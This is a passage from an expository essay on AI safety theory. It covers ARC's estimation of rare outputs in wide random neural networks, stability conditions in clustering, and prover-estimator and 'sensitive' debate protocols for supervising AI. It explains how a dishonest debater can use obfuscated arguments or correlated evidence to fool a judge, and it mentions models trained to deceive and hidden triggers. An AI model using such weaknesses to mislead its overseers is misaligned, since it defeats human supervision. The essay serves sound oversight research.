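Of these results, this one comes closest to a guarantee for non-random weights. But training determines the signs of a network's weights as well as their sizes, and the signs encode much of what the network has learned. A version with random signs is therefore a step towards the worst case, but it wouldn't cover trained networks.

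### Wide random networks

The most developed result concerns a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed function to every number in the result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw the weights at random, fix them, and estimate that particular network's average output over random Gaussian inputs. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer.

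Their estimator summarizes the distribution of each layer's activations by its *cumulants*, without running the network on any input. The first-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, the second-order ones are their variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. Each neuron adds up many random contributions, so in a wide network these departures are small. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input, calculates those of the next layer up to some order K, and continues layer by layer to the output.

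In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible and the algorithm can drop them. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink as n grows, so the algorithm has to separately handle terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues removed this handling and a related correction, the error stopped falling as the network got wider.

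For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, they proved that the best version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², provided that ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², which is longer by a factor of the width, n. The theorem is about very wide networks and gives no guarantee at any particular width, so they also measured the results at width 256 with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

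| Hidden layers | Best versions compared with sampling at equal arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 2 | error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | worse than sampling when K = 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the algorithms often lose to sampling, because ARC has not optimized them for the hardware.

The results for rare events bear more directly on safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output was 1 if a number exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, which turned the average into a small probability. Their mechanistic estimate used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Sampling that many times does worse than guessing 0 once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it was more accurate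 than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

In this experiment, an estimator did far better on rare events than the principle requires. But the conditions were favorable, because the weights were random, the inputs came from a known formula, and nothing was designed to conceal its behavior.

Because the estimates vary smoothly with the weights, developers can use them for training. Wu and colleagues trained a small network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by reducing the estimated error, without showing it any inputs. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees hold only for random networks, and training makes the weights less random.

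The method also weakens as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K for L hidden layers. If so, going from 4 layers to 32 at width 256 would make the bound about 500 times larger for K = 3. In 2026 ARC set up a public contest with AIcrowd, a competition platform, to find better methods. The contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, offered at least $100,000 in prizes and started with networks of width 256 and 8 hidden layers. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods not to use sampling.

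The next phase of the contest was harder. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by the pseudonymous entrant skibidi toilet (2026), describes a network with 32 layers and a budget of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations. That is enough for roughly 65,000 runs of the network, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used. The contest is a fair test of ARC's view of random networks, because a win by a sampling method would count against that view.

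### From random weights to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out with random weights, and the inductive step is to update the estimator's advice after each step of training. According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), the present algorithm doesn't extend to trained networks by itself because it tracks the lowest-order departures from a Gaussian. In a trained network, specific higher-order departures can matter more, and the advice would have to identify them.

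By late 2025, ARC had got as far as networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last layer of weights. Here the advice can hold a compact summary of the function the network computes before its final step. ARC believes an algorithm could learn this summary alongside ordinary training. Computing the average output from the summary requires summing an infinite series, a problem ARC had only partly solved. Even very small trained networks are hard to explain. Another ARC project, *AlgZoo*, collects trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has interpreted.

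Winer describes the general plan as an attempt to turn worst-case instances of the principle into average-case ones. Trained weights are very unusual compared with random ones, but they may be typical of some other distribution. For example, suppose training makes half the neurons in every layer copies of the other half. Almost no random network has this structure, but the trained network may be typical of those that do. If the advice describes this distribution, an estimator that works on average over it should work for this network too. Winer's larger example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all of AlphaZero's weights, but the program takes a very long time to run. He suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the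 last.

*Competing with sampling* contains a version of this idea based on compression. A set of weights is efficiently compressible if a much shorter program can rebuild it quickly. An estimator that worked for all incompressible weights would be enough, because the advice for any other weights could be their compressed form. The hope is that any structure that misleads an average-case estimator also allows compression. ARC has since said that this doesn't quite work as stated, because a network might first scramble its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the structure that matters could then be in the scrambled result.

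This plan would remove the adversary by finding a distribution for which the adversary's choice is ordinary. The explaining algorithm has to find that distribution, and nobody has shown that an algorithm can do so in about the time training takes. If the algorithm picked the wrong distribution, the estimator would give a wrong probability of catastrophe without warning, because it cannot check the advice.

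No formula describes what people type into a chatbot, so Winer would learn the distribution of real inputs from samples, which the rule against extrapolation seems to forbid. He makes an exception because training has optimized the model to look good, and possibly to deceive, while nobody has optimized the world's data that way except attackers who poison it.

Winer calls many of his thoughts about structure half-baked. He says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem where an estimator has to be told about structure, and that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

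## Stability assumptions in clustering and in debate

ARC hopes to estimate how often a model misbehaves without anyone having to follow the explanation. In AI debate, another proposal for supervising capable systems, two AIs argue over a claim until what remains is simple enough for a weaker judge, usually a person, to decide. The strongest theorems about debate cover only arguments whose conclusion doesn't change when the parts contain small errors. Algorithms researchers had already studied a similar condition, most thoroughly for clustering, though the debate papers don't cite that work.

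### Hard only when it doesn't matter

Clustering means sorting points into groups of nearby points. In the *k-median* version, the analyst picks k of the points as centres and assigns every point to its nearest centre, aiming to minimize the sum of the distances from points to their centres. The *k-center* version minimizes the largest of these distances, and *k-means* minimizes the sum of their squares. No known polynomial-time algorithm finds the best grouping on every instance for any of these problems.

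People who cluster data usually believe that the data fall into real groups. If the best grouping depends on the third decimal place of some distance, it probably reflects nothing real, and little is lost if an algorithm misses it. Bilu and Linial (2009), in *Are stable instances easy?*, argue that in many practical situations only sufficiently stable instances are of interest, and ask whether those are easier to solve. A clustering instance is *γ-stable* if an adversary cannot change the best grouping by multiplying each distance by its own factor between 1 and γ.

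Suppose the k-median rule splits four points on a line, at positions 0, 1, 5 and 6, into two groups. The best grouping is {0, 1} and {5, 6}, with a total distance of 1 + 1 = 2. The next best is {0} and {1, 5, 6}, with the second group's centre at 5 and a total of 4 + 1 = 5. Both totals include the distance between 5 and 6, so stretching it raises them equally. To make the second grouping as good as the first, the adversary has to stretch the distance between 0 and 1 from 1 to 4, so the best grouping survives every factor below 4. With the points at 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5, it survives only factors below 1.5.

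An algorithm can use stability to find the best clustering. If a k-median instance is 3-stable, its best grouping stays the same even when an adversary triples all the distances inside one cluster. Every point must therefore be more than three times as far from any other centre as from its own. The triangle inequality then implies that two points in different clusters are always farther apart than any member of either cluster is from its own centre. An algorithm can therefore start with each point alone and keep joining the two closest groups. Each true cluster is complete before any of its members joins an outsider, so all the true clusters appear at some stage, and a quick search finds the best k groups.

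Awasthi, Blum and Sheffet proved that a method of this kind works for a factor of 3. Balcan and Liang (2011), in *Clustering under Perturbation Resilience*, lowered the factor to 1 + √2, or about 2.41. Makarychev and Makarychev (2016), in *Metric Perturbation Resilience*, reached 2, with an exact polynomial-time algorithm that covers k-median, k-means and k-center. The factor can't go lower in general, because no polynomial-time algorithm solves all k-center instances with a stability of 2 − ε unless NP = RP, which would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm.

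### Whether real data are that stable

A factor of 2 is a strong requirement. In a 2-stable k-median instance, every point must be more than twice as far from any other centre as from its own. A customer who lives 10 km from one shop and 18 km from the next breaks the condition, and a large data set will nearly always include such a point.

The usual motivation for stability also supports a much smaller factor. If distances have measurement errors of about 5%, an analyst has reason to want a grouping that survives a factor of 1.05. An instance with a stability of 1.9 easily meets that requirement, yet k-center is hard on some instances with that stability unless NP = RP. The theorems therefore don't prove that clustering is "hard only when it doesn't matter." The situation is somewhat better for k-means in ordinary space, where *k-center Clustering under Perturbation Resilience* (2015) cites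 an algorithm that runs in time linear in the number of points, but exponential in the number of clusters and in 1/(γ − 1), which is 20 for γ = 1.05.

Bilu and Linial concede that under reasonable models of random instances, the probability of getting a stable instance is zero or tends to zero as the problem grows. This doesn't trouble them, because they don't expect interesting data to look random.

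Later work weakens the assumption. Balcan and Liang also give k-median algorithms for data where a small fraction of the points may change cluster after the perturbation. *Clustering under Local Stability* (2017) defines stability for each cluster separately, so the guarantee can hold for stable clusters even when other parts of the data are unstable. *Bilu–Linial Stable Instances of Max Cut and Minimum Multiway Cut* (Makarychev, Makarychev and Vijayaraghavan, 2013) gives an algorithm for Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts so that the links between them have the greatest total weight. The algorithm either finds the best split or certifies that the instance was not stable enough, which is a form of the tested assumptions described earlier.

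### A flaw that neither debater can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AIs against each other in a zero-sum game. They take turns making short statements, and a human decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, the first debater, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. The second, Bob, picks a subclaim he thinks is false, Alice splits that one, and so on. With ten subclaims per split and three rounds of splitting, the whole argument has 1,000 basic claims, but the judge checks only one.

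This works if Bob can always tell which subclaim is false. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power could decide any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger than NP. But real debaters have limited computing power too. In 2020 Beth Barnes, working with Christiano, reported that in experiments with human debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer that both sides knew was flawed, but neither could find the flaw. They named this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

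In the standard example, x is the product of two large secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the candidate factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor of x. Bob can run a fast test that shows x is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten subclaims is false. He would have to factor x to say which one, and much of modern cryptography relies on that being infeasible. Whichever interval he picks, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones.

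The trouble comes from how the argument combines its steps. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 steps to all be right, and a judge gives each step a 0.99 chance, independently of the others. The conclusion then has a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the judge lowers each step to 0.98, the conclusion drops to about 0.13, though hardly anyone can tell a 0.98 step from a 0.99 step. Without independence, the conclusion can be even less likely. If exactly one step is wrong and nobody knows which, each step still has a 0.99 chance of being right, but the conclusion is certainly wrong.

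If a conclusion needs only a majority of the 100 steps to be right, its chance of being right barely changes when per-step accuracy goes from 0.98 to 0.99. At 0.98 the average number of wrong steps is 2, and by Markov's inequality the chance that 50 or more are wrong is at most 4%, however the errors are correlated. At 0.99 it is at most 2%. If the errors are independent, both chances are below 10⁻⁵⁰.

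### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, turn this difference into a condition. Take a list of correct answers to the subclaims and a rule that combines them into an answer to the main claim. The step is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε > 0 and every random way of corrupting the list that makes each single answer wrong with probability at most ε,

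P(the combined answer changes) ≤ ρ·ε.

If all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100. If a majority is enough and all 100 are true, ρ is 2. In the paper's example, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority takes errors in a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Spreading those errors evenly over the favourable studies makes each one wrong with probability 1/4 and always changes the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

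In their protocol Bob only states probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The main theorem of the first preprint contained an error, because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of its overall probability. The corrected protocol, from July 2026, has d rounds of splitting and goes as follows.

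1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A coin with that probability of "yes" is tossed by a trusted party, and Alice receives 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches her answer.
2. Alice declares Bob's latest probability too low, too high or about right, and splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over all the possible lists of answers to the subclaims.
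4. The trusted party draws one list from Bob's distribution, and the agreed rule combines it into an answer to the current claim, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she receives this answer minus Bob's earlier probability, times the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she receives the reverse.
5. Alice picks one subclaim. Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute, and the debate returns to step 2 with a stake ρ times larger.
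6. After the last split, the judge decides the remaining claim directly. Alice receives the difference between the verdict and Bob's probability, with the sign she predicted and a stake of 1.

Bob always loses what Alice gains. The theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her splits are ρ-stable, she can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, however powerful. And for every Alice there is a Bob, with computing power not too far above hers, who holds her average payoff to at most

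P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is as small as one likes, at the price of a larger Bob. The best Alice can do is therefore to answer truthfully almost all the time.

### Where the proof uses stability

Only the first part of the theorem needs stability. Suppose six of nine studies support the drug, and the claim is that a majority do. Two of the six would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 3. With one round of splitting, the opening stake is 1/9, the stake for the consistency check in step 4 is 1/3, and the judge's stake is 1. Alice correctly answers yes. The table shows her expected payoff against different Bobs.

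| What Bob does | Opening | Consistency check | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives true probabilities throughout | 1/9 | 0 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Says 0 at first, then admits the truth about the studies | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Says 0 and keeps his story consistent | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The same, but the claim needs all of 18 true subclaims | 0 | 0 | 1/18 | 1/18 |

In the third row, Bob has to deny the majority with certainty, so he doubts two of the six favourable studies, chosen at random, and each has a probability of 2/3 in his distribution. Alice picks one, the judge confirms it, and Bob's penalty is 1 − 2/3. In the last row, he needs to doubt only one of 18 subclaims, so he is off by 1/18 on each, and his penalty for lying is smaller than it would have been for telling the truth.

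The general proof follows the same pattern. If Bob's error on a claim is e, stability means he must make an error of at least e/ρ on some subclaim to stay consistent. The stake there is ρ times higher, so he can't reduce his penalty by passing the error down. At the bottom, the judge penalizes him by more than he gained at the start. The proof fails for an unstable split because the errors shrink faster than the stakes grow.

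The second part of the theorem, which limits a dishonest Alice, holds even for unstable arguments. If one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can say which, Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. Alice will almost certainly pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 1%, and he can do the same in the next round. For the general case, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who guesses uniformly and correct his probabilities whenever Alice could run a test that distinguishes them from the truth. They prove that few corrections are needed. But the procedure requires the true answers, so nobody can carry it out. It shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but he would still have to be found through training.

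His size also grows as 2^(3q), because he handles a distribution over all lists of q answers. This factor is about 134 million for nine subclaims and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for 18. This growth is a problem for the stability assumption, because claims backed by a comfortable majority of evidence tend to have many parts.

### A simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee

The 2025 theorem is about average payoffs over a distribution of questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict on any particular question. Alice must also commit to her strategy first, and Bob's is tailored to it. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still believed that an average-case analysis was necessary. In October, four of the six published a protocol that doesn't use one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for every question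 and every strategy Alice might use.

Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the published papers support her, when in truth no majority does. She must be lying about at least a sixth of all papers, so a random paper from her two-thirds exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4. If she instead claims 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could be enough to give her a false majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Her split has a sensitivity of 50, so she loses if ρ is below 50.

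For other rules of combination, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights equals ρ, and Bob uses weights that achieve it. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore finds a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ when he picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. He doesn't need to know which answers are false or be as clever as Alice.

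Over d rounds he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1 in 1,024, and the probability that 7,000 debates all miss the lie is about 0.1%. If each claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only put questions to the judge can do much better. When every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two basic questions coincide, any such protocol needs at least 0.9·ρ^d questions on that particular argument to be right 95% of the time. This is instance optimality relative to all such protocols.

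The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. With these numbers, a judge who is wrong about one basic claim in 1,000 would rule against an honest Alice about as often as random sampling might catch a dishonest Alice.

### Whether arguments about safety are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement because, when every step relies on fuzzy human judgment, one should distrust a conclusion that needs many imprecise steps to be exactly right. They expect ρ to be small where the truth comes from aggregating many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science or legal arguments. They add that an unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, since the protocol rejects such arguments whether they are true or false. One stable argument is enough, and training rewards Alice for finding it.

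In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post on the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) proposed making an argument stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence for each basic claim, provided each claim has enough such pieces. They left open whether most questions have such evidence and whether a judge could recognise it as independent.

In the comments, Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She said the condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She also didn't think the protocol solves the examples in her original account, where the difficulty was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not to reject both. She cited Christiano's counterexample of a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing translations. The model may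 get a sentence's meaning right without having a compact, stable argument for it. Irving agreed with her general assessment and wanted more experiments with human debaters.

The problem is worse for safety claims because of their form. "This program has no hidden vulnerability" is true only if every part of the program is clean, so with 1,000 parts the obvious split has a ρ of 1,000. The opposite claim needs only one bad part, and a debater who can point to it has an argument with a ρ of 1. Debate therefore works much better for someone who knows of a danger than for someone arguing that there is none. The claim that a training method causes no catastrophe in any world in S has the same form, since it must hold in every one of those worlds.

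Debate can still work when one step of an argument is unstable. The chances of catching a lie multiply from round to round, so an argument with 12 essential links at the top and stable evidence underneath needs about 12 times as many debates as its lower part alone. Ten such steps in a row would multiply the number of debates by 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion.

Backing each link with many pieces of evidence helps only if they don't share a source of error. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note by a newcomer to the field, describes how this fails. Suppose each piece is wrong 5% of the time, always because of the same blind spot. Each piece does as well on any individual check as an independent one would, but the majority is also wrong 5% of the time, however many pieces Alice adds. The note concerns the 2025 version. Under the corrected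 definition, a vote with a wide margin is stable even if the errors are correlated, but a stable vote can still be wrong. This matters for AI debaters because evidence gathered by copies of one model may well share its blind spots.

Experiments haven't yet tested any of this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow the 2025 protocol on questions about long texts. Alice's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, and she hardly changed during training. Bob's accuracy hovered around 60%. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But they list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations, and say that the results don't refute the theory. Their experiments included no obfuscated arguments. The study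 shows that a weak Alice can't split claims coherently, but not whether a strong one could find stable arguments.

### When nobody can walk away

Clustering and debate use stability for different reasons. If the best grouping changes with every small error in the data, an analyst can usefully conclude that the data contain no clear groups. In debate, a conclusion can be definite even when the argument for it is unstable. A number either has a factor in a given interval or doesn't, and a 1,000-step proof is either right or wrong, even though one bad step would ruin it.

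Debaters also choose how to split the claim, whereas clustering data come from the world. If one split is unstable, an honest Alice can look for another, and under Li and colleagues' rules Bob can disqualify a dishonest Alice for using an unstable one. This protects the judge from being fooled but doesn't supply an answer when a true claim has no stable argument. If the claim is that a system is safe to deploy, rejecting it means holding back a system that may be harmless, and a developer under pressure may then decide without the debate.

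Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for claims that depend on every step and debate for claims that rest on accumulated evidence. The claim that a neural network contains no hidden trigger fits neither category well. It's about every input, so the obvious argument for it is unstable, and nobody knows how to write the proof.
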